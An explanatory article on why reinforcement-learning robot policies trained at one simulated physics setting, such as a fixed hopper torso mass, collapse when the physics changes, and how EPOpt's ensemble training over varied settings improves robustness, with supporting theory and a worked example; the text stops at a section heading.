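# Why reinforcement-learning policies trained in one simulator setting fail when the physics changes, and how ensemble training helps

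## What does it mean to train a policy in one simulator setting and test it in another?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, a formula scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high scores become more common. Robotics researchers use it to train robots to walk, run and hop, mostly inside physics simulators. A simulator needs physical values, such as the weight of the torso and the friction of the ground. A controller trained with one fixed set of values often falls over when they change. In *EPOpt* (short for Ensemble Policy Optimization), Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) measured this failure on simulated robots and reduced it by training one controller on many simulators with different physical values.

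### Policies, returns and policy gradients

A policy is the rule that maps what the body senses to the torques it applies at its joints. In EPOpt, the policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units that takes in positions and velocities and outputs one number per joint. The software draws each joint's torque at random from a bell curve centered on that number, and training adjusts the width of the curve along with the network's weights. Without this randomness, the body would try only movements that the current policy already favors.

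An episode is one attempt, in which the simulator places the body in a starting pose and the policy acts step by step until the body falls or the episode reaches its step limit (1,000 in these tasks). Each step earns a reward, a number that a hand-written formula computes from things like speed and effort. The return is the total reward over the episode. Training algorithms usually discount it, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1, but the returns that Rajeswaran and colleagues report are plain sums.

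Policy-gradient training repeats a short loop. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. For every action taken, estimate its advantage, meaning how much better things went after that action than they usually go from the same state. Then shift the network's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become likelier and actions with a negative one become rarer. In symbols, the direction of the shift is

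g = average over all recorded steps of ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ

where θ stands for the weights, πθ(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ, and Aₜ for the estimated advantage. The first factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action likelier; the second sets the size and the sign of the push. Torso mass and friction appear nowhere in the formula. The physics enters only through the episodes that the simulator happened to produce.

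An update that changes a working policy too much can ruin it. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy's action probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a simpler method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20 percent, in a single update. The EPOpt experiments use TRPO. PPO has since become the standard choice for legged robots. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, attribute this to its robustness and how well it scales across many simulators in parallel, but add that it uses data inefficiently because it cannot reuse old experience.

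### Why the training happens in a simulator

One reason to train in simulation is the number of trials required. Each EPOpt update used 240 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the main hopper comparison took 200 updates, for a total of 48,000 episodes. At the hopper's usual 0.008 seconds per step, that is up to 107 hours of nonstop hopping for a body with three joints. Recent runs are much larger. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), training a policy for a robot with 12 motors took 1.966 billion samples, or about 455 days of experience at 50 actions per second. The samples were spread over 4,096 simulated copies, so each copy needed only 2 hours and 40 minutes of simulated time. This kind of parallel simulation makes possible the training time in the title of *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15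 Minutes* (2025).

The other reason is danger. A half-trained policy falls constantly, and on hardware each fall means wear, possible breakage and a person standing by to set the robot upright. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives these reasons for training in simulation first, as nearly all current locomotion research does. It also estimates that tens of millions of interactions would take months of continuous operation on a real robot. That looks high, since 50 million actions at 50 per second take under twelve days, so the estimate needs slower control or a lot of time for resets and repairs. The concern about wear is justified, though, as a small robot trained directly on hardware in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually wore holes in its own feet.

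The number of trials needed is a somewhat weaker reason to train in simulation than it used to be. According to *STRIDE* (2026), four-legged robots can now learn to walk within minutes of real-world practice, but humanoids are harder to train, partly because of falls. STRIDE's own method teaches two humanoid models to walk from 14 minutes' worth of samples, but in simulation.

A simulator only approximates the real world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure precisely on a real machine, and that some of them change as parts wear. They distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in return when the same policy runs in both. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap if the policy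 tolerates the difference, and ensemble training relies on this.

### A family of simulators

To study wrong physical values in isolation, Rajeswaran and colleagues define a whole family of decision problems, one for each choice of physical values p:

M(p) = ⟨S, A, Tₚ, Rₚ, γ, S₀,ₚ⟩

Every member of the family shares the set S of states the body can be in, the set A of actions it can take, and the discount γ. The transition rule Tₚ gives the next state (or the odds of each possible next state) from the present state and action. Rₚ is the reward, and S₀,ₚ is the distribution of starting states. All three can depend on p, but the transitions matter most here. If two hoppers start in the same pose at the same speed and apply the same torques, but one torso weighs 3 units and the other 9, the bodies accelerate differently and a moment later are in different states.

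A setting gives a value for every entry of p. For the hopper, p has four entries: torso mass, ground friction, damping in the foot joint, and armature, which is extra inertia at a joint. Rajeswaran and colleagues use ranges centered on mass 6, friction 2.0, damping 2.5 and armature 1.0.

The training settings are drawn from the source distribution, which represents what the experimenter believes about the physics before seeing the real system. For torso mass, it is a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, truncated at 3 and 9. The target setting is the one in which the trained policy has to perform. Ideally, some value of p reproduces the target setting exactly, but this is never quite possible for a real robot because the simulator leaves out some effects.

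Direct transfer means running the trained policy in the target setting with no further training there and scoring it by its average return. In the EPOpt experiments, the target is also a simulator, which stands in for a robot. This is less realistic than testing on a robot, but it makes the result much easier to interpret. If the experimenter changes only the torso mass and the return collapses across many episodes, the change in mass caused the collapse.

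The policy has no access to p. Its only inputs are the current positions and velocities, not mass or friction, so in a given state it produces the same spread of torques whether the torso weighs 3 or 9. Rajeswaran and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that quantities like friction are usually unknown on a real machine. They contrast their approach with earlier work on parametrized skills, in which the controller receives the task's parameters at test time. A policy with memory could in principle work out p from how the body responds, but the EPOpt network has no memory.

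Ensemble training here means training a single policy in many settings of an ordinary physics simulator, with equations that people wrote down. "Ensemble" has other meanings in machine learning. Some researchers train several neural networks to predict a body's motion from data and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Others train several policies and combine their outputs. Rajeswaran and colleagues mention replacing the simulator with learned neural-network models only as a long-term goal.

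Similar ideas appeared earlier in computer animation and robotics. In *Optimizing Walking Controllers for Uncertain Inputs and Environments* (2010), Wang, Fleet and Hertzmann tuned simulated walkers for the best average return under random pushes, steering commands, starting states and motor noise, but did not vary body masses. In *Ensemble-CIO* (2015), Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov optimized one movement plan across 10 copies of a humanoid model with perturbed limb masses, centers of mass and contact points. A real Darwin-OP robot then walked forward without falling in 90 percent of trials. EPOpt extended the approach to neural-network policies and drew new simulator settings from a continuous distribution.

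### The hopper and the half-cheetah

Both test bodies run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and move in only two dimensions. The hopper is a torso on a single leg, with four parts (torso, thigh, leg and foot) joined by three hinges. The policy sets the torque at each hinge. The hopper's state is 12 numbers: the torso's forward position, height and tilt, the three joint angles, and the velocity of each of these six. Many implementations leave out the forward position, which doesn't affect balance, so their state has 11 numbers.

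At every step the hopper earns

r = vₓ − 0.001‖a‖² + 1

Here vₓ is the forward speed, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques, and the final 1 is a bonus for staying up. According to Gymnasium's current documentation, the standard *Hopper* task limits each torque command to between −1 and 1, so the torque penalty never exceeds 0.003 per step. In practice, the reward depends almost entirely on speed and staying up.

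The episode ends early if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts too far. Rajeswaran and colleagues print the tilt condition as |θ| < 0.2, where θ is the forward pitch in radians. The "<" must be a misprint for ">", because the hopper starts almost exactly upright and the printed rule would end every episode at once. In Gymnasium, the episode continues only while the angle stays between −0.2 and 0.2. Since 0.2 radians is about 11 degrees, a "fall" in these experiments includes a lean that a person might well recover from.

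The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner seen from the side, with 8 body links, 6 joint torques and an 18-number state. Its reward has the same form as the hopper's, but the weight on squared torque is 0.1, a hundred times larger, so wasted effort lowers the reward more. It gets the bonus of 1 while its head stays above −0.25 relative to the torso, and the episode ends when the head drops below that height. Rajeswaran and colleagues vary mass, friction, damping and armature in this task too.

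Rajeswaran and colleagues treat a return above 2,500 as roughly the mark of a hopper that moves forward for the whole episode without falling. The bonus for staying up contributes 1,000 of that. The other 1,500 corresponds to an average speed of 1.5 meters per second, or about 12 meters over the 1,000 steps, which last 8 seconds. A hopper that keeps the same speed but falls at step 200 collects about 500, and one that stands still for the whole episode collects about 1,000. A low return therefore usually means an early fall, while a return near 1,000 could come from a hopper that barely moves or from a fast one that falls partway.

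## What happens when a policy trained at one torso mass meets another?

Rajeswaran and colleagues first changed only the mass of the hopper's torso. They trained three policies, one each at fixed torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and a fourth, called the ensemble policy here, on masses that changed from episode to episode. Then they ran all four on hoppers with light, medium and heavy torsos, with no further training.

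### Four policies with the same amount of practice

All four policies have the same small network and learned by TRPO. Each trained for 150 updates, with 240 episodes of up to 1,000 steps before each update, for a total of 36,000 episodes, or at most 36 million steps. The ensemble policy therefore had no advantage in network size or number of episodes.

In all of those episodes, the torso mass was 3 for the mass-3 policy, 6 for the mass-6 policy, and 9 for the mass-9 policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists a torso mass of 3.53 for the standard hopper task in this simulator, so a torso of mass 9 is about two and a half times as heavy as usual.

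To train the ensemble policy, the software drew 240 new torso masses before each update and ran one episode at each, keeping the mass fixed throughout the episode. It drew the masses from the source distribution, which is centered on 6 and cut off at 3 and 9. About seven in ten draws land between 4.5 and 7.5. In a typical batch, only about six masses are below 3.5 and another six are above 8.5, so the policy got little practice with the lightest and heaviest torsos.

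Varied masses are not the only difference between the ensemble policy and the single-setting policies. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained the ensemble policy with ε = 0.1, so after a starting phase each update used only the worst tenth of the episodes, 24 out of 240. Any advantage over the single-setting policies could come from the varied masses, from training on the worst episodes, or from both. Their later experiment with four varying parameters separates the two effects.

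### Reading the curves

The results appear as four plots, one for each policy, of average return against the torso mass of the test hopper. Each point is the average over a number of episodes run at one mass with the policy frozen. A policy that performs well at every mass has a high, flat curve, while a fragile policy has a curve that is high near its training mass and drops as the mass moves away from it.

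The shaded band around each curve runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of returns. At each point on the curve, all episodes use the same policy and body, and Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in starting conditions. They use the lower edge of the band as a stand-in for the worst case.

The band matters because the average return can be far from the return of any actual episode. If half the episodes at some mass end in a fall with a return of 500, and the other half run to the end and collect 2,500, the average is 1,500, but the band stretches from 500 to 2,500. A narrow band means that nearly every start leads to the same result, with the hopper staying up if the band is high on the plot and falling if it is near the bottom.

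### Fragile specialists and a steady generalist

Each of the three single-setting policies became unstable at torso masses only slightly different from the one it was trained on, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward. Rajeswaran and colleagues report that the ensemble policy succeeded almost uniformly across the masses tested, with almost no loss of performance at any of them.

The failure of the mass-6 policy is the most instructive of the three. An experimenter who believed the true mass was around 6, and could train at only one value, would choose 6, yet the resulting policy broke down at nearby masses. The policy trained at the heaviest mass, 9, also failed with lighter torsos. Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that no single torso mass gives a policy that works across the whole range. They tried only three values, but these were widely spaced and each policy failed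 close to its training mass. A fourth value therefore seems unlikely to cover a range in which the heaviest torso has three times the mass of the lightest.

Ensemble training might make a policy move cautiously on every body, because it must cope with all of them. Rajeswaran and colleagues set out to test this, and they saw almost no such loss of performance in the torso-mass test. The direct evidence is weaker than the smooth curve suggests, because measuring the loss at a given mass requires a specialist trained at that mass, and specialists exist only at 3, 6 and 9. At 4.5 or 7.5, the ensemble policy can be compared only with its own performance at other masses. All the test masses also lie within the range it trained on, so the experiment tests interpolation.

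### Why a small change in mass costs so much return

The return drops steeply because of how the task counts reward. Leaving out the tiny torque penalty, the return is approximately

return ≈ T × (v + 1)

where T is the number of steps before the episode ends and v is the average forward speed. A hopper that lasts all 1,000 steps at 1.5 meters per second collects 2,500. If a heavier torso merely slowed it by 20 percent, to 1.2 meters per second, it would still collect 2,200, a loss of 12 percent. If the heavier torso makes it fall at step 400, it collects 1,000, a loss of 60 percent, even though it moved at full speed until then.

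A hopper keeps collecting reward when it leans 0.19 radians but gets no more once it leans 0.21. A slight difference in how the body lands can decide whether it collects any reward for the rest of the episode.

An episode also gives the hopper many chances to fall. As a simplification, suppose that the risk of falling is the same at every step:

| Risk of a fall at each step | Average steps completed | Approximate return at 1.5 m/s |
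|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 630 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 250 |

A hopper with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step loses, on average, more than a third of the full return over a 1,000-step episode. Real falls do not happen at a constant rate, since a policy controlling an unfamiliar body is likely to fail in the same way each time. But the calculation shows why a policy can act correctly at almost every step on a new body and still score very badly.

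A recent experiment on a different hopper task suggests that the 0.2-radian lean cutoff does not itself create the collapse. In *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model*, Hong, Park and Pesaranghader (2026) raised the hopper's torso mass by 30 percent, the same proportion as going from 6 to 7.8. Each episode had 500 decisions. Over 20 evaluation seeds, the unmodified controller's average return fell from 567 to 243, a loss of 57 percent. The controller had learned on one body, but unlike the plain policies in EPOpt, it plans each action with a learned model of the body's motion.

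### How much weight the hopper result can bear

The percentile bands can mislead a reader about reliability because they show how much one trained policy's return varies with its starting position, not how much the result would vary if someone trained the policy again from different random weights. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from one training run to the next, so a single lucky or unlucky run could shift a whole curve. Rajeswaran and colleagues do not report how many runs or which random seeds they used for each curve, even in a longer version of their paper with extra appendices.

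Current practice is stricter. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs a similar hopper test with altered torso masses, using five training seeds. It averages each policy's score over 20 episodes and plots 95 percent confidence intervals across the seeds. With such intervals, readers of EPOpt could have judged how consistently its results would recur across training runs.

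*An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019), a follow-up to the ensemble work, also trained hoppers on varying torso masses with 150 updates of TRPO, but chose which masses to simulate instead of drawing them all at random. The policies kept their performance across the range of masses while using 75 percent fewer episodes. They came close to or exceeded the best EPOpt results in every case but one, a hopper trained on especially small batches. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* separately took hoppers trained at the standard mass of 3.53 and tested them at other masses. Policies trained against an opponent that disturbed their movement held up significantly better than ordinary ones.

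A smaller defect is that the torso-mass test results appear only as curves. A reader can see that a policy collapses, but cannot tell exactly how far from its training mass the collapse begins or how small the "almost no" loss is.

The more important limitation is that the experiment varied only one parameter on one body. Torso mass was a favorable choice for showing fragility, since Rajeswaran and colleagues found that mass and friction affected the hopper's performance more than the other parameters they varied. The hopper is also unusually unstable because it has only one leg and nothing to catch it when it tips. In Hong and colleagues' tests, a 30 percent increase in torso mass cut the hopper's return by more than half but left the two-legged walker's at 985, almost exactly its normal score. Weakening all the motors by 30 percent reduced the hopper's return from 567 to about 7, but the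 walker's only from 985 to 958.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same unevenness on a larger scale when it compared 17 methods for making policies robust under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but the gain varied with the task and the source of the disturbance, and both groups deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. The hopper curves are therefore good evidence that a policy trained in one setting can be extremely fragile, but poor evidence of how fragile a policy for another body will be.

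### A bicycle-robot policy that worked only in simulation

The target hoppers in EPOpt were simulated. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a physical robot, a small riderless bicycle with a powered rear wheel, a steering fork and two motorized joints in its upper body. It is a reasonable physical counterpart to the hopper because it has to balance constantly.

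The team normally trains its policies with domain randomization. In each simulated copy of the robot, the software varies the ground friction between 0.5 and 1.2, the mass by up to 10 percent either way and the center of mass by up to 3 centimeters. It also varies joint friction and shoves the robot at random moments. To see what this contributed, the researchers trained another policy with all of it switched off. They then tested both in simulation on trails of five difficulty levels, with 4,000 simulated robots per level. The share of robots that survived was:

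| Trail difficulty | Trained with randomization | Trained without randomization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 94% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 97% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 3 | 86% | 94% |
| 4 (hardest) | 78% | 88% |

Policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell at once on the physical robot, even though the policy trained without it survived more often at every level in this table. That policy was also only slightly slower, averaging about 2.6 meters per second against 2.7.

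The simulated test did not reveal the problem because it ran with randomization off, the same setting in which the unrandomized policy had trained. This is like testing the mass-6 hopper policy only at mass 6, where a specialized policy performs best.

Ensemble training barely reduced the hopper's performance, but the randomized bicycle policy survived ten percentage points less often on the hardest trails than the one trained without randomization. Both bicycle policies had only 3,000 rounds of training, against 16,000 for the team's main policies, so the difference might shrink with longer training.

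The hardware evidence is weaker than it seems, because Jenelten and colleagues mention the falls in a single remark and do not give the number of attempts. The simulated comparison uses only one training seed per policy. They also switched off the simulated sensor noise along with the physical variation. A policy trained only on perfect readings might well shake when it receives real, noisy ones, so the vibration could come as much from the missing noise as from the fixed mass and friction. The comparison supports training on varied conditions in general, but it does not show which of the variations the robot needed.

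Even with randomization, the physical robot was less reliable than the simulated one. On an indoor course with a slalom, a ramp and a landing on stairs, a policy trained with randomization succeeded in 99 percent of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. Both real failures came just after the landing, and the researchers attribute them partly to the robot's lack of a joint that would let its upper body correct a large sideways roll.

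## Why does training in one setting produce a fragile policy?

The policy trained at torso mass 6 fell at nearby masses even though its simulator correctly computed the motion of a mass-6 hopper. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this kind of failure, and more than one can be true at once. Some are directly supported by experiments, while others are supported only by a proof about much simpler machines or have little support at all.

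### Training counts the return in one setting only

Training in a single setting means solving one problem:

maximize η(θ, p₀) over the weights θ

Here η(θ, p) is the average return of the policy with weights θ in setting p, and p₀ is the training setting. The optimization problem leaves out the returns in all other settings, so they do not affect the solution.

Suppose two hoppers both stay up for 1,000 steps with a torso mass of 6. One never leans more than 0.10 radians. The other leans up to 0.19, just inside the 0.2 limit, and is 1 percent faster. Training favors the faster one, although a slightly different landing would end its episode. The random torques used in training partly discourage leaning so close to the limit, because a policy that falls whenever its torques vary a little collects less reward. The policy therefore gains some margin against torque noise, but it has a margin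 against a heavier torso only by chance.

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested part of this argument in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with the algorithms TRPO, PPO and DDPG, then changed the conditions, including the robot's mass. The algorithm with the best training return was not the best under the changed conditions, so training return is a poor guide to robustness. The best evidence on whether the optimal policy for one setting tends to keep the robot close to falling comes from control theory.

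### Doyle's counterexample

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control deals with machines whose motion follows linear equations. The controller works from noisy measurements and minimizes the sum of squared deviations and squared effort. Engineers can compute the optimal controller exactly. If this controller can observe the machine's full state, it is guaranteed to keep the machine stable even when the motors deliver half or twice the commanded force.

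In the 1970s, researchers did not know whether any such guarantee held when the controller had to estimate the state from noisy measurements. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that none did, using a machine with two state variables and one motor as a counterexample. By choosing the weights in the cost and the level of noise, Doyle could make the tolerated error in motor strength as small as desired, even though the controller was still optimal for its model.

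Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran a simple form of reinforcement learning on a version of this machine. They started from 30,000 random policies and improved each with 100 gradient steps. The best policy they found cost 8.3 percent more than the exact optimum, and it was slightly harder to upset:

| Controller | Becomes unstable if motor strength rises by | or falls by |
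|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 0.07% | 2.0% |
| Best policy found by learning | 1.1% | 3.7% |

The controller closer to the optimum had the smaller margin. Venkataraman and Seiler then multiplied the motor strength by a random factor during training, with ranges of up to 40 percent either way. Wider ranges produced larger margins but worse performance. This is ensemble training with a single varying parameter. Adding more random disturbance to the motion would not have increased the margin, since in Doyle's example the optimal controller's margins shrink as the disturbances grow.

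The linear theory is only an analogy for the hopper, whose equations are nonlinear and change abruptly when its foot touches the ground. The hopper's policy also reads exact positions and velocities, and with full information the linear theory does guarantee a stability margin. Doyle's result shows that optimality alone does not ensure robustness, but it doesn't show that a mass-6 hopper under the best possible policy is close to falling.

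### The body drifts into states it never visited in training

Training adjusts the network's weights using only the states that the body reached. In any other state, the network still outputs torques, but training never adjusted them for that state. A hopper in steady motion repeats nearly the same cycle of poses and speeds, so training covers only a narrow range of states. With a heavier torso, the first step ends in a slightly different state, where the policy is probably still adequate. The next torques shift the body a little further from the usual cycle, and after enough steps the hopper may be in a pose that never occurred in training.

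Researchers have tested this explanation without changing the physics. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found that a simulated walker walked very well when it started upright and close to its usual walking cycle, but fell after a small push, even though its body and the ground were the same as in training. Policies trained from a wider variety of starting poses recovered from large pushes. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) likewise reports that policies trained from a narrow range of starting states often failed in parts of the state space they had probably never visited.

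The 2017 experiments also give reason to doubt that deep neural networks cause the fragility, because many of the fragile policies were linear, with each torque a weighted sum of the positions and velocities. On the hopper, a linear policy reached a return of 3,651, compared with a published 3,668 for a neural network.

So unfamiliar states can make a body fall even when its mass hasn't changed. It is less certain how much of the heavier hopper's failure they cause, because a heavier torso also changes the effect of each torque in familiar states.

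### How small errors grow with the length of the episode

Kearns and Singh proved the simulation lemma in 2002 for problems with a finite number of states. It guarantees that every policy earns nearly the same return in two simulators if every transition probability and reward in one is close enough to its counterpart in the other. This condition is demanding because the permitted error shrinks with the square of the product of the number of states, the number of steps and the largest possible return.

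A later form is easier to read. Suppose that both simulators give the same rewards, between 0 and 1 per step. Let q be the largest share of next-state probability on which they disagree, from any state. Over an episode of H steps,

change in return ≤ q · H(H − 1)/2

At each step, the two simulated bodies diverge with probability at most q. After that, their rewards can differ by at most 1 at each remaining step, so the total difference can be nearly H if they diverge at the start but is close to zero if they diverge near the end. Summing over all steps gives the bound, which grows with the square of the horizon H.

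Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, pointed out that this calculation lets the same episode go wrong repeatedly, so that the total chance of an error can exceed 1. Counting each episode's departure only once gives a smaller limit that no further analysis can improve:

change in return ≤ H − (1 − (1 − q)ᴴ)/q

With q = 0.001, the two bounds work out as follows:

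| Steps in the episode | Older bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | The latter as a share of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 368 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 12,498 | 4,007 | 80% |

At 5,000 steps the older bound exceeds the largest possible return, so it is uninformative. An error that barely reduces the return over ten steps can reduce it by more than a third over a hopper's full episode. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this growth in the effect of errors is why some researchers who train policies inside learned simulators keep each simulated run to fewer than about ten steps.

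Lobel and Parr's bound is exact in a case that resembles a hopper. In one simulator, the body stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a chance q at each step of entering a state with no reward and no way out, which has the same effect as a fall that ends the episode. With q = 0.001, the average loss is 37 percent, the same as for the hopper with a constant 1-in-1,000 risk of falling. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that the dependence on the horizon is real, so improvement has to come from how people train simulators rather than from sharper analysis.

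The lemma can't predict where the hopper's collapse begins, because it gives only an upper bound on the loss and a policy may lose far less. For a given state and set of torques, MuJoCo computes a single next state, and a heavier torso produces a different one. The two don't overlap, so q jumps to 1 whether the torso is one gram heavier or twice as heavy. The bound is then consistent with losing everything after the first step. Other versions use the distance between the two next states, but they work only if nearby states have similar consequences, which is a poor assumption when a foot lands badly.

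### One hop with a heavier torso

A rough calculation shows how a moderate change in mass can make the hopper fall. Suppose the torso weighs 6 kilograms and the other three parts together weigh 9, for a total of 15. (The 9 is an invented figure, as are the force and timing below.) If the torso becomes 30 percent heavier, at 7.8 kilograms, the total rises by only 12 percent, to 16.8.

During push-off, the leg presses on the ground with an average force of 300 newtons for 0.15 seconds. Part of that force supports the body's weight, and the rest accelerates the body upward. The lighter hopper leaves the ground at 1.53 meters per second and the heavier one at 1.21.

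The flight therefore lasts 0.31 seconds for the lighter body and 0.25 seconds for the heavier one. At 0.008 seconds per step, the heavier hopper lands about eight steps earlier. A 12 percent increase in total mass shortens the flight by 21 percent.

In the air, the leg has to swing forward into place for the landing. If it swings at the usual rate, it covers only 79 percent of the distance before landing, so the foot comes down too far back. The upward force from the ground then acts behind the body's center of mass and tips the torso forward.

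The hip can apply a torque to bring the torso upright. But the torque that worked for the lighter torso gives the heavier one about 23 percent less angular acceleration, while gravity tips both at the same rate. If the lean exceeds 0.2 radians, the episode ends.

The sketch holds the leg's force fixed, but a real policy would react. As the torso leans further, the policy will usually apply a stronger correction, which may be enough to keep a body upright if it is easy to balance. This is likely one reason the two-legged walker in Hong and colleagues' tests was almost unaffected by a 30 percent heavier torso.

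EPOpt provides some indirect evidence for the steplike loss. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained one policy with all four hopper parameters at their average values and tested it on a grid of other settings. The median return was 1,323, with a quarter of returns at 646 or lower and a quarter at 3,088 or higher, so the same policy completed the course in some settings and fell early in others. Many results lay in between, as one would expect if hoppers fall at different points in the episode. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of landing badly from the effect of the rule that ends the episode.

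### Do networks exploit the simulator?

Rajeswaran and colleagues write that their result is unsurprising because deep networks are very good at exploiting systematic regularities in a simulator, but they don't test this explanation. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly warn that a policy meant for a physical robot can score well in simulation by exploiting inaccuracies in the model.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (November 2026) provides direct evidence from a different kind of simulator, a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The researchers rebuilt this simulator from 10,000 recorded moments of walking, none of them a fall. The rebuilt versions accurately predicted recordings they had not trained on, but policies trained inside them failed in a conventional physics simulator. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at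 most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in the conventional simulator.

The policies were fragile because training had pushed them into regions where the simulator's errors worked in their favor. Their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original developers' policy. Even when given the true history, the rebuilt simulators predicted a real fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases.

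Simulator flaws don't explain the result of the torso-mass experiment. MuJoCo computes falls from equations of motion, and it simulates a hopper of mass 6 as accurately as one of mass 7, so the policy trained at mass 6 could not have exploited a flaw that was absent from the test. It could only have exploited the fact that the mass never changed, which is another way of saying that its training goal included only one setting.

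Exploitation matters more when the policy will run on a robot or in another simulator. *SKooP* (2026), a method for training legged robots, trained its policies in Isaac Gym, which sets armature to zero by default. In MuJoCo, zero armature led to failure, so the researchers normally tested there with 0.005, and none of the runs they tabulate failed. The failure at zero may come from how MuJoCo handles the value rather than from the policy. Either way, copying a parameter from one simulator to another does not guarantee the same physics.

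### The policy cannot observe the mass

The torque needed to hold a leaning torso steady is proportional to its mass, so at the same lean and speed, a torso of mass 9 needs 50 percent more torque than one of mass 6. The policy reads only positions and velocities, so it has to respond to both torsos the same way.

The same holds for much larger robots. The humanoid policy in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) receives 47 numbers at each moment, and mass is not among them. The paper also shows mathematically that a change in physical parameters acts like an extra torque at the joints that varies with the robot's state.

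This explanation is mathematically sound, but it cannot account for the hopper's failure on its own. EPOpt's ensemble policy could not observe the mass either, yet it performed well across the whole range. So some fixed rule for computing torques from positions and velocities was good enough for every torso mass from 3 to 9, and training at one mass did not find it. Hidden mass may still limit how well a policy can do over wider ranges or on other bodies.

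### Would more training in the same setting help?

Training longer in the same setting probably wouldn't make the policy less fragile. Extra updates at mass 6 continue to optimize the return at mass 6, and in Doyle's example the controller closer to the optimum was more fragile. The single-setting hoppers also trained for as many episodes as the ensemble policy, so too little training doesn't explain why they did worse.

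Training that brings the body into new states can help. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied the number of random seeds used in training, including on a simulated throwing task called Thrower. More seeds significantly improved results on starting states that were more spread out than those used in training. Combined with the walker results, this suggests that training from a wider range of starting states would help a hopper recover after a slightly wrong landing, though it would not teach the hopper how a heavier torso affects its movement.

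Some of the fragility may also come from the machine being controlled. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) studies how much recorded data is needed to learn a good controller for an unknown linear system. It proves a lower limit, for any learning algorithm, on how much worse the learned controller performs than the best one. The limit depends on how sensitive the best controller's performance is to errors in the system's parameters, and on how much the data reveals about those parameters. For variants of Doyle's example the limit is severe, even when the controller has a history of past observations. The theorem covers linear systems and learning from recorded data, so it doesn't apply directly to a hopper in a simulator with unlimited episodes, but it fits the finding that the same change in mass ruined a hopper and barely affected a walker.

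To find out whether longer training makes hopper policies more fragile, one could train several at mass 6 for 150 updates, as in EPOpt, and several more for 1,500, using different random seeds, then test them all at masses from 3 to 9. If the longer-trained policies performed well over a narrower range of masses, over-optimization would be a cause of fragility for the hopper as well as for Doyle's system. EPOpt did not include this comparison.

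## What does a case solved by hand show?

No one can solve the hopper's equations by hand, so the explanations above rest on experiments and analogies. A block sliding on ice has one physical parameter, its mass, and its policy has one adjustable number. A few lines of algebra therefore show exactly how much performance the policy loses after training at one mass and after training at several.

### The block and its cost

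A block of mass m slides on frictionless ice. Let v be its velocity error, the difference between its actual velocity and the velocity it should have. At each step the controller reads v and gives the block an impulse (force multiplied by time) of −k·v. The number k is the gain, and it plays the part of the network's weights. An impulse changes velocity by the impulse divided by the mass, so

next v = v − (k/m)·v = (1 − k/m)·v

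The controller sees v but not m, just as the hopper's policy sees positions and velocities but not torso mass.

Start at v = 1 and add up the squared errors. This total is a cost, so lower is better. Write r for 1 − k/m. After t pushes the error is rᵗ, and the cost is

1 + r² + r⁴ + … = 1/(1 − r²) = m²/(k(2m − k))

The sum is finite only if r lies between −1 and 1, which means k lies between 0 and 2m. A gain below m removes part of the error at each push, and a gain of exactly m removes all of it at once. Between m and 2m the block overshoots, but by less each time. At 2m it reverses direction at every push without slowing down, and above 2m every push makes the error larger.

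### Training at mass 6

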